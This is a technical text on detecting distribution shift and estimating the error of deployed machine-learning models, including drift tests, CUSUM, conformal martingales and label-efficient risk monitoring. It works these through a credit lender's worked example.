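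du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example in which not even the borrowers change. A scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new credit provider enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, so every potential customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier. A drift test cannot distinguish this from the arrival of riskier customers, so somebody has to investigate the cause.

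### How often PSI raises false alarms

In small batches, random variation alone can push PSI over its thresholds. The reference sample has sampling error too. If it contains m cases, then PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows the same chi-square distribution, a result used in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022). The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so with no shift

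expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With ten bins, 50 recent cases and a large reference sample, this is 9/50 = 0.18, well above the first warning level.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the population stability index (PSI) reaches 0.25. With ten equal bins, 50 borrowers and no shift, it did so in 23.6 percent of samples. With 500 borrowers and a moderate shift, it did so in only 0.03 percent.

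The formula helps explain why, with 50 records a day, PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days of Singh's experiment. The data had 14 features, and the PSI detector used ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. Under the chi-square approximation, each feature has a 35 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If an alarm on any feature counts and the features are independent, the detector raises a false alarm on 99.8 percent of days. With 200 records, expected PSI falls to 0.045, and Singh observed alarms on an average of 1.6 days.

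With 100 records, however, the approximation predicts about seven alarm days, whereas Singh observed 29. Nearly empty bins may partly explain the difference, because adding or removing a few records in such a bin can change PSI considerably.

Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the fixed thresholds with ones that depend on the sample size and the number of bins. Their statistic is

Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ,

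and they test whether the change exceeds a tolerated amount instead of whether there is any change at all. But their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, it is about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percent of the portfolio. The lender may prefer to set the tolerance from the harm. Each extra percentage point in the bad slice costs it 100 unexpected defaults a year, while growth among borrowers whom the model gets right costs nothing.

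### Three other tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical variable without dividing it into bins. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of cases with a value of at most x. The gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m). In the lender's example, the gap for account age is about 0.037. Compared with a reference of 100,000 loans, the threshold is 0.016 for a month's loans and 0.068 for a day's, so the monthly test would catch the change and the daily one would probably miss it.

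These thresholds assume a continuous variable. For grouped answers, the right threshold depends on the share of the reference data in each group. The test is also insensitive to rare extreme values. If a software fault multiplies 1 percent of incomes by 100, D can rise by at most 0.01.

Like PSI on single features, the KS test can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose the self-employed stay at 20 percent of borrowers and those with new accounts stay at 10 percent, but the share in both groups rises from 2 to 6 percent. The unexpected defaults triple, but every single-feature test finds no change.

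Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are reference cases and y and y′ are recent ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, cases are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero. Shuffling the cases between the groups shows how large a value can arise by chance.

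Suppose k is 1 if two borrowers give the same answers about employment and account age, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in the shares of the four combinations of answers. When only the overlap changes, each share moves by four percentage points, so MMD² is 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064. The test can therefore detect a change that no single feature shows. But if the kernel also compares the other 28 answers on the form, similarity depends mostly on answers that have not changed, and the signal is much weaker.

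In Singh's experiment, MMD with default settings detected almost none of the shifts, even when the ages in the data rose by 20 years. Age was only one of 14 features. A kernel chosen for the expected change might have done better.

The third method trains a classifier to tell reference cases from recent ones and tests it on held-out cases. An AUROC near 0.5 means it found no difference. The classifier can learn which combinations of feature values have changed, but a change in a small group barely affects its AUROC. If the slice grows from 2 to 6 percent of cases and all other groups shrink in proportion, even the best possible classifier has an AUROC of only 0.5 + (0.06 − 0.02)/2 = 0.52.

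Singh's version raised an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6. It detected the shift on at most 46 percent of the days tested, and only when the shift was large. It used logistic regression, which adds up one effect per feature. If only the overlap between self-employment and new accounts changed, such a classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5, while one that can represent combinations of features could reach about 0.56.

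### Repeated testing

A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate gives about 12 false alarms a year if the lender runs it on each of 250 working days. If the lender tests 30 independent features a day at that rate, at least one test gives a false alarm on 79 percent of days. Singh reports far fewer false alarms for the KS test, on at most 0.4 days in 30 on average. Fourteen independent tests a day at 5 percent would give false alarms on about 15 of those days, so Singh's figures are not a reliable guide to the KS test's false alarm rate.

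The Bonferroni correction works here as it does in a search for slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 percent, the lender divides 5 percent by 7,500, the number of tests. An alarm then requires a change of about 4.5 standard errors instead of 2. The change in the bad slice's daily count, at 5.7 standard errors, would still raise an alarm.

However, testing each day's data separately fails to combine evidence across days. The change in the share of self-employed borrowers is only 1.6 standard errors in one day's data, so a daily test would rarely raise an alarm. In ten days of pooled data, the same change is more than five standard errors.

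### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The user specifies a distribution f₀ for normal cases and a distribution f₁ for cases after the change. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, each new case x then updates a running score W:

W ← max(0, W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

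Suppose the lender wants to detect when the slice grows from 2 to 6 percent of loans. A loan in the slice adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 to the score, and any other loan adds ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042. Starting from zero, one loan in the slice raises the score to 1.10, and ten other loans lower it to 0.68. A second loan in the slice raises it to 1.78. While the slice makes up 2 percent of loans, the downward steps outweigh the upward ones on average, and the score keeps returning to zero. At 6 percent, the score rises by an average of 0.027 per loan.

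Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long period without change does not delay detection of a later one. When false alarms are rare, CUSUM's average delay is close to the theoretical minimum, log γ / I, where γ is the average number of loans between false alarms and I is the average rise of 0.027 per loan. With one false alarm per 100,000 loans, the delay is 11.5/0.027, or about 430 loans, roughly one working day. With one per million, it rises to about 520 loans.

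Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between speed and false alarms with normally distributed data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. In their example, a threshold of 2 detected the change after 60 more observations, though the average delay at that threshold is roughly 200. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

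To make this calculation, the lender must assume what the change will look like. If the slice grew to only 3 percent, the score designed for 6 percent would still fall on average, and the monitor would seldom raise an alarm, even though unexpected defaults would have risen by half. The lender can run several CUSUMs designed for changes of different sizes, but this produces more false alarms.

### Conformal martingales

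CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. A conformal martingale instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This guarantee holds however often someone checks the data, so the test is called anytime-valid.

As in conformal prediction, the method ranks each new case's score among reference scores. The conformal p-value is approximately the share of reference scores at least as large as the new one. If the data have not changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

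The test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each p-value before seeing it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses several bets, including one that multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so the gambler gains when p is below 0.5. If the p-values are evenly spread, no strategy makes money on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. An alarm set to go off at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off falsely.

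If a shift confines the p-values to the lower half of the range, this bet typically reaches 20 dollars after about 14 cases. But before the shift, it typically loses about 4 percent per case, so after 1,000 such cases the gambler has almost nothing left and needs about 210 cases after the shift to recover the losses. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its score to zero whenever it would become negative.

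The classic version adds each new case to the reference sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that cases from after a change then make later ones look normal, especially if the change comes early. Keeping the reference fixed prevents this, but any chance peculiarity of that sample then affects every p-value, and the gambler could profit from it even if nothing has shifted.

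One remedy is to charge the gambler for the uncertainty in the reference sample. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on an earlier method of this kind. The charge is proportional to the size of the bet and to the margin of error of the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference cases and 95 percent confidence, that margin is about 0.043. The gambler can expect to profit only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the margin.

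This limits what the lender can detect. When the slice grows from 2 to 6 percent, the average p-value moves by at most 0.02, even if the slice has the most extreme scores. The lender would need more than about 4,600 reference loans to detect the change in this way.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) has no proof that covers the fixed reference, so it reports only measured false alarm rates, taken from test streams without a shift. It does not claim that these rates hold for longer runs.

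Liu and colleagues also address the losses during quiet periods. They divide the initial dollar among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each new case and keeps the money safe until then, so the gambler who starts right after the shift has lost nothing. Later starters receive less, but even the roughly 2.5 millionths of a dollar given to the one who starts at case 4,001 is a far smaller handicap than thousands of losing bets. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can avoid such growth.

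The first test used simulated scores that rose by one standard deviation. The older method, which has a fixed reference, took a median of 24 cases to detect the shift when it came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 unshifted cases. Across the simulated shifts, the new method was two to four times as fast as the older one when the shift came that late.

Another experiment monitored the uncertainty of an image classifier that received 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method. The corruptions were severe, and the method can detect only shifts that affect the chosen score.

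### Harmful and harmless shifts

A martingale can give strong evidence of change without showing whether the change matters. Prinster and colleagues showed this with a model of medical spending. After 500 cases, they changed the mix of people in the data. The model's 90 percent prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time, but a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm.

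WATCH gives more weight to reference cases of a kind that has become more common, then uses a martingale to test whether the weighted reference data match the new data. It raised no alarm on the medical data. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. If the weighted test raises an alarm and the input-only one does not, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

This adjustment could hide the lender's problem. If the slice triples, WATCH counts each reference loan in it about three times. Those reference loans already have a 15 percent default rate, so the new loans match them and WATCH raises no alarm. The lack of an alarm is correct because the link has not changed, but the forecast for the slice is still 5 percent and unexpected defaults have tripled.

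Martingales can also miss harmful changes. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), where the mix of outcomes changed, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent. A martingale that compares new cases only with one another cannot detect a shift that is present from the first case. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports more encouraging results on wine-quality data, where the martingales rose sharply soon after the change and grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

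Martingales can detect changes quickly when outcomes are available. Prinster and colleagues compared them with a method that tracks the error rate directly, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent for both. On three data sets in which the link between inputs and outcomes changed, standard martingales took 115 to 192 cases on average to detect the change, while direct tracking took 475 to 813. But the martingales' scores used the true outcomes, so the lender would have to add 12 months to any such delay.

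### Changes in how the model uses its inputs

A test can concentrate on changes that affect the model by comparing feature attributions instead of raw inputs. An attribution is the part of a forecast that an explanation method assigns to one feature. For a model that adds up independent features, a common choice is

attribution of feature j = βⱼ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where βⱼ is the feature's weight in the model. If the share of borrowers with paperless statements doubles but the model gives that answer no weight, its attribution stays at zero and there is no alarm.

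Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls a change in the distribution of feature attributions an explanation shift. In experiments on synthetic and real data, he found that looking for explanation shifts was a more sensitive way to detect changes in model behaviour than comparing input distributions.

Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the forecasts. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how a change in one feature can raise predicted risk while a change in another lowers it, leaving the average forecast the same. An analyst who watches only that average would miss both changes, but they would show up in the two features' attributions.

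This approach cannot detect changes in features that the model ignores. If the lender's model gave no weight to account age, the attributions for that feature would stay at zero as new accounts increased, even if those accounts were the reason for the unexpected defaults. Attributions also depend only on the model and its inputs, so they cannot reveal pure concept drift, such as the effect of the couriers' pay cut.

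## Tracking the error rate before outcomes are known

A drift test can show the lender that its applications have changed, but not how many more of its forecasts are now wrong. To count the wrong forecasts, the lender needs the outcomes, which arrive 12 months later. In the meantime, it can estimate the current error rate from past outcomes and new applications, or pay to learn a few outcomes early.

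### Reweighting past outcomes

Importance weighting reuses past loans with known outcomes, but counts each according to how common its type has become. A loan with input x gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and the estimated current error is the average of w(x) times the loss. If the bad slice grows from 2 to 6 percent of loans, each past loan in it counts three times and every other loan counts 0.96 times. Last year's 200 unexpected defaults become 600, which is the right answer, and the lender has it as soon as it knows the new mix.

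With 30 features, analysts get the weights from a classifier that distinguishes new applications from old ones, as in a drift test. If they train it on equal numbers of each and it gives an application a 75 percent chance of being new, that application's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

The estimate is correct if the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the past loans include every type of borrower who now applies. The couriers' pay cut breaks the first condition. Their applications look the same as before, so their weights stay at 1 and the estimate does not change. A new market breaks the second condition by bringing in types of borrower with no past loans to reweight.

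A software fault can break the method too. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one test, they simulated a failed join between two data tables, so that half of the users were recorded as having zero activity. Importance weighting treated these users as if they had stopped listening, and people who stop listening leave more often. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

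| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with a past one and assigns it the past record's outcome. This is suitable when the data have changed because of a recording fault, but not when behaviour has really changed.

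Leest and colleagues handle the two causes separately. They first damage the past data in the same way as the live data, for example by blanking the same share of records and filling the gaps as the live software does. They then reweight the past data using only columns the fault did not affect, run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. On LendingClub loans with simulated missing data, the estimated accuracy was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for importance weighting and 6.7 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score, assuming no change did slightly better than the new method.

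The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In week 6 of a 12-week trial on the subscriber data, correcting a changed payment code would have helped the most. Fixing a failed join would have helped little, even though the failure affected many users.

These tests favoured the method, because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them. The estimate still missed a sharp deterioration in week 8 of the trial, when the share of users leaving almost doubled. The cause is unknown, but a change in how users' features relate to their decision to leave could have this effect. Outcomes in that trial arrived 37 days late.

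### Using the model's confidence

If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Writing qᵢ for the highest class probability on case i, the estimate is

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers first use labelled validation data to correct their confidence. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy. Difference of confidences subtracts the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Both corrections are useful only if they still fit the new data.

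The lender's example shows how a single correction can fail. Last year the model forecast a default rate of 4.0 percent and the actual rate was 4.2 percent, so the lender adds 0.2 percentage points to its forecasts. When the slice triples, the average forecast rises to 4.04 percent and the corrected forecast to 4.24 percent, but the true rate is 4.64 percent. The correction still adds only 200 defaults to the model's forecast, although the actual number now exceeds that forecast by 600.

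*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that uses a separate correction for each predicted class and averages several estimates, based on scores such as the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. The researchers tested it under 6,572 conditions on photographs, skin lesions and MRI scans. In the classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its F1 estimates were still off by 14.8 points, down from 20.6. Errors also remained large when the mix of classes changed drastically. On images from only the two rarest classes, class-specific corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

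Correcting separately for each predicted class would not help the lender, because any forecast below 50 percent counts as a prediction of "repaid" and nearly all borrowers fall into that class. Correcting separately for each slice would work as long as each slice's error stayed the same. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and recommend checking it on a small labelled sample when the shift is more severe.

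Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy as the share of new cases whose confidence exceeds a threshold, instead of averaging their confidence. The threshold is set so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the whole validation set. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of validation cases, and 90 percent of all validation cases have confidence above 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if only 80 percent of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80 percent.

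This method can work even when the confidence values are wrong, as long as the share of low-confidence cases rises and falls with the share of errors. Confident mistakes break this condition. The network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks, so this method would count most of the dogs as correct.

### Agreement between models

Another method is to train two copies of a model with different random seeds and use the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. Suppose that on one type of case, 80 percent of copies would answer A and 20 percent B, and that the correct answer is A in 80 percent of such cases and B in the rest. Two random copies then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent. A single random copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32 percent.

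If every copy answers A when the correct answer is B, the copies are always wrong but never disagree. Copies can share mistakes even without a shift. The ImageNet classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues were wrong on about 24 percent of ordinary photographs, but two copies disagreed on only 16 percent.

A model with different training is less likely to make the same mistakes. FRAP, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, gets a second opinion from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Their main choice is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. FRAP has four steps:

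1. Rescale CLIP's scores so that its probabilities on the new images are as close as possible to those of the model under test.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's probabilities match this average, Σⱼ p(j) p̂(j), where p is the tested model's probability for class j and p̂ is the average.
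4. Choose a threshold on labelled validation data so that the share of images below it equals the error rate there. The share of new images below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

The following are average errors over 18 image test sets.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| COTT, an optimal transport method | 6.7 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
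| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 |
| Disagreement between models | 14.9 |

FRAP's lead over COTT is small, and the ranking varied between data sets. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by only 2.0. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the answers from the foundation model, CLIP, with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the other steps, such as the threshold, rather than from CLIP's answers.

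The lender could use a credit bureau's score as a second opinion. That would reveal the couriers' problem only if the bureau had newer information about them, such as missed payments on other debts.

### Two worlds with the same applications

Suppose 1,000 couriers apply for loans, and the lender doesn't know whether the delivery platform has cut their pay.

| World | Applications | Average forecast | Default rate a year later |
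|---|---|---|---|
| Pay unchanged | 1,000 couriers, last year's income | 5% | 5% |
| Pay cut | The same 1,000 applications | 5% | 15% |

Every method above computes its estimate from past loans, new inputs and model outputs. These are the same whether or not the platform has cut pay, so the estimate is the same too. An estimate of 5 percent is ten points too low if the platform has cut pay. The best compromise, 10 percent, is off by five points either way. More applications would not help, because they would also look the same in both cases.

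*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version for classifiers that return a set of possible answers, as some conformal methods do. The set must include the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent, for each class separately. Returning every class always meets this requirement, so the question is whether the sets can also be small enough to be useful.

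The proof compares two worlds with the same inputs, which fall into groups A and B. One class occurs in group B in both worlds, but in group A only in the second world. The model's scores make this class look implausible in group A. A rule that uses no new labels must return the same sets in both worlds. To meet the requirement in the second world, it has to include the class for many inputs in group A, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first. Randomising the sets does not prevent this. For the couriers, a safe rule would often have to return "repay or default", which does not help a lender decide whether to lend.

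The theorem allows any change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Restricting the possible changes can make label-free estimates valid again:

- Under **covariate shift**, importance weighting works if past data cover the new inputs.
- Under **label shift**, the lender can work backwards from the inputs to the default rate. Suppose 30 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of other borrowers have a recent missed payment. The share among all borrowers is then 10.8 percent if 4 percent will default, and 11.6 percent if 8 percent will.
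- **A bounded density ratio** limits how much more common any combination of input and outcome can become, which gives the lender a ceiling on the default rate but no precise estimate.

No one can confirm from the applications alone that any of these restrictions holds. In one test, Han and colleagues moved a classifier from clip art to photographs. Its prediction sets contained the right answer 98 percent of the time overall but only 19 percent of the time for the worst class. Using the clip art to set a separate threshold for each class raised the rate for the worst class to 86 percent. When a model that recognises human actions was moved to data from a different sensor, separate thresholds still left the worst class at about 0.1 percent.

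### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

Once some outcomes arrive, the lender can measure the error directly. It will want to check after each new outcome, so it needs an anytime-valid method, such as a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that, with 95 percent confidence, all contain the true value, however long the series runs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas build a monitor on this idea in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They first compute an upper limit U on the model's average loss before release. After each new outcome, they compute a lower limit Lₜ on the running risk, the average expected loss over all t cases since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when

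Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If U and the sequence of lower limits each have a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual change, but the loss must have a known maximum. Default forecasts meet that condition, while financial losses may not.

In one experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits received images that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. The monitor was set to tolerate a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only the sideways shift raised an alarm consistently, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes.

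The running risk reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the lender monitors the bad slice with a tolerance of five points, and its forecasts are right for the first 1,000 loans. If the error then jumps to ten points, the running average takes another 1,000 loans to reach five. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, so that some test begins just after the change. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases.

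Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this monitor for use when outcomes are unavailable. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors and track how often it predicts a large error. They tested this on four data sets, including home-equity credit and California house prices, after removing most examples of certain groups from the training data. The second model explained less than 30 percent of the variation in error size, but it flagged 40 to 90 percent of the cases with large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

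The false alarm guarantee requires that flagged cases with small errors do not become more common. The lender's data would violate this condition. Even in the bad slice, 85 percent of borrowers repay, and each repaid loan counts as a small error. If the second model flags the whole slice and the slice's share of loans triples, these wrong flags rise from 1.7 to 5.1 percent of all loans.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few true ones

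Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines many cheap labels from a machine with a few true ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current error as

η × (machine-estimated error on unlabelled cases) + (true error on labelled cases) − η × (machine-estimated error on labelled cases),

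where η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. Suppose a language model acts as judge and marks 12 percent of another model's 1,000 answers as wrong. People check a further 100 answers and find 20 errors, where the judge finds 14. With η = 1, the estimate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18 percent.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. A good judge's estimates of the model's errors are close to the true errors, so the difference between the two varies little and the corrected estimate is more precise. The method builds a confidence sequence from these corrected estimates and uses the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas to raise an alarm.

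In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 the researchers added questions it could not answer correctly. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The true error crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with true labels alone raised one at about step 530.

The gain depended on the judge. With η fixed at 1, the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, brought the average alarm forward only to step 528. Adjusting η to the judge's recent reliability brought it to step 509, and with GPT-4.1 as judge the alarm came at step 450. Relying on machine labels widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the confidence limits. It therefore speeds up detection only if the judge reduces the variation enough to outweigh this.

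An image experiment gave a similar result. The error crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false alarm probability of 25 percent, and allowing a lower probability would lengthen all these delays.

A small set of labels can also help evaluate several models at once. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined several classifiers' scores on 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method estimates which combinations of scores are typical of each true class, then uses them to assign probable labels to the unlabelled cases. Its performance estimates had 5.1 times less error than estimates from the labelled cases alone. The method requires both sets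 of cases to come from the same distribution.

That requirement is a problem for the lender, which only knows the outcomes for last year's borrowers. A correction based on those outcomes would reflect last year's errors and wouldn't account for the couriers' pay cut. To use either method on current loans, the lender needs some current outcomes.

### Choosing which outcomes to learn first

Suppose a loan officer can reliably tell whether a loan will default by inspecting the borrower's bank account after three months. How many of these checks does the lender need to distinguish a 15 percent default rate in the bad slice from the forecast 5 percent?

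With 52 checks, the lender can raise an alarm at six or more defaults. This happens 4.5 percent of the time if the forecast is right and 81 percent of the time if the true rate is 15 percent. With 100 checks and an alarm at ten defaults, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2.8 percent and the chance of detecting the higher rate rises to 94 percent. If the officer could recognise only half of the future defaults, the lender would need roughly twice as many checks.

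The lender can also test after every check by betting, as in a conformal martingale. The lender starts with one imaginary dollar. Each default multiplies that money by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each sound loan multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 = 0.89. If the true default rate is 15 percent, the money reaches the 20-dollar alarm level after about 50 checks on average.

Random sampling is far less efficient. The table shows roughly how many checks are needed for an 80 percent chance of detection, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

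| How the lender samples | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Only loans in the slice | 52 |
| Random loans, examining the slice separately | 2,600 |
| Random loans, comparing only the overall default rate | 60,000 |

The second figure is 52 divided by the slice's 2 percent share of loans. The third is so high because the slice raises the overall rate only from 4.0 to 4.2 percent.

Suppose the lender suspects ten slices, each with a forecast default rate of 5 percent, and can check 1,000 loans. If it checks 100 loans per slice and raises an alarm at 12 or more defaults, the chance of any false alarm stays below 5 percent. If one slice actually has a default rate of 15 percent, this rule will detect it 84 percent of the time. A random sample of 1,000 loans would contain only about 20 from that slice, and an equally strict rule would detect the problem about 17 percent of the time.

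Han and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their problem, where every class needs its own threshold. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed at least 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 cases drawn at random left 59 percent of the classes with fewer than 91 labels. They cannot choose cases by true class before labelling them, but the lender can tell a borrower's slice from the application.

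To estimate the overall error from such a sample, the lender multiplies each slice's error by that slice's share of current loans and adds the results. The lender also needs to check some of the remaining borrowers at random, because a sample limited to suspect slices would miss failures elsewhere. These random checks find only widespread failures. With 200 of them, the lender could reliably detect a ten-point error only in a group that makes up at least about a quarter of the remaining borrowers.

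## Monitoring lending and house-price models

The lender has to wait 12 months after granting a loan to learn whether it has defaulted, but applications, loan officers' decisions and the borrower's first few payments give some information about the outcome sooner.

### Early signs of trouble

The mix of applications is the first data available. A drift test on it can show within days that a group for which the model is known to perform badly is growing, but it can't show that couriers' pay has been cut.

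Loan officers may notice the pay cut because they talk to applicants and read the news, so they sometimes know things that the application form leaves out. They can override the model by deciding against its recommendation. Suppose officers normally reject 2 percent of the applications that the model would approve, but this month they reject 10 percent of those from couriers. The reason may be the pay cut, a rumour or prejudice. The lender should ask the officers why they overrode the model, but it can't treat the override rate as a measure of the model's error.

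Missed payments are closer to the outcome, default. Suppose 20 percent of the borrowers who will default miss a payment in their first three months, compared with 1 percent of the others. From January to March, the lender grants 500 loans in its bad slice. If the 5 percent default forecast were right, about 10 of these borrowers would miss an early payment. At the true default rate of 15 percent, about 19 do, which is roughly three standard errors more.

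The lender has this evidence at the end of June, nine months before it knows all the defaults among the same loans. If it waited until then, it would grant another 1,500 loans in the slice, with 150 unexpected defaults. But the calculation depends on early missed payments having their usual relationship to default.

### Comparing loans of the same age

New loans have had little time to default, so a growing lender can look safer than it is. Suppose 4,200 of last year's 100,000 loans have defaulted, and 500 of this year's 100,000 have so far. The default rate across both years is 2.35 percent. If the lender had made twice as many loans this year, with the same risk, the rate would be only 1.73 percent. Credit analysts therefore group loans into vintages, based on when the lender granted them, and compare vintages at the same age.

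Public loan data can hide this problem. Shoeibi and colleagues warn that the LendingClub release they used keeps only loans whose final status was known when the data were collected. The recent loans in it are therefore those that ended early, through default or early repayment.

If 150 of 1,000 recent loans will eventually default, the true default rate is 15 percent. The rate among loans that have already ended can be higher or lower, depending on how many of the other 850 borrowers have repaid early. If 50 of the defaults have happened and 170 of the other borrowers have repaid early, 220 loans have ended and 23 percent of them are defaults. If 340 of the other borrowers have repaid early instead, the rate is 13 percent.

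### Applicants who never get a loan

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender whose model is too optimistic about a group finds out when the loans default, but if the model is too pessimistic and the lender rejects the whole group, it will have no repayment data to reveal the error.

Suppose the model forecasts a 25 percent default rate for recent immigrants and the lender rejects them all, although only 8 percent would default. Methods that compare forecasts with the lender's own outcomes cannot detect this error.

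Analysts sometimes use reject inference, which uses the outcomes of similar borrowers who got loans to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This works only if the two groups are alike in every way that matters for repayment. If the rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere, credit records can help by showing whether they repaid those loans, though the terms were different.

The most direct test is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. With 50 such loans, the lender could conclude that the 25 percent forecast is too high if seven or fewer default. A result that low would occur 4.5 percent of the time if the forecast were right and 96 percent of the time if the true rate were 8 percent. If the forecast is right, the lender should expect about 12 or 13 defaults. Loans that officers approve by overriding the model are a poor substitute, because officers pick the applicants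 who look safest to them.

### Recalibrating or retraining

Once outcomes show that the forecasts are wrong, the lender can recalibrate the model or retrain it. Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. The simplest version adds the same constant to the log-odds of every forecast. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can correct each forecast level by a different amount. Neither method can reverse the order of two borrowers' forecasts. Retraining fits new parameters and can change that order, but the lender then has to test and approve what is in effect a new model.

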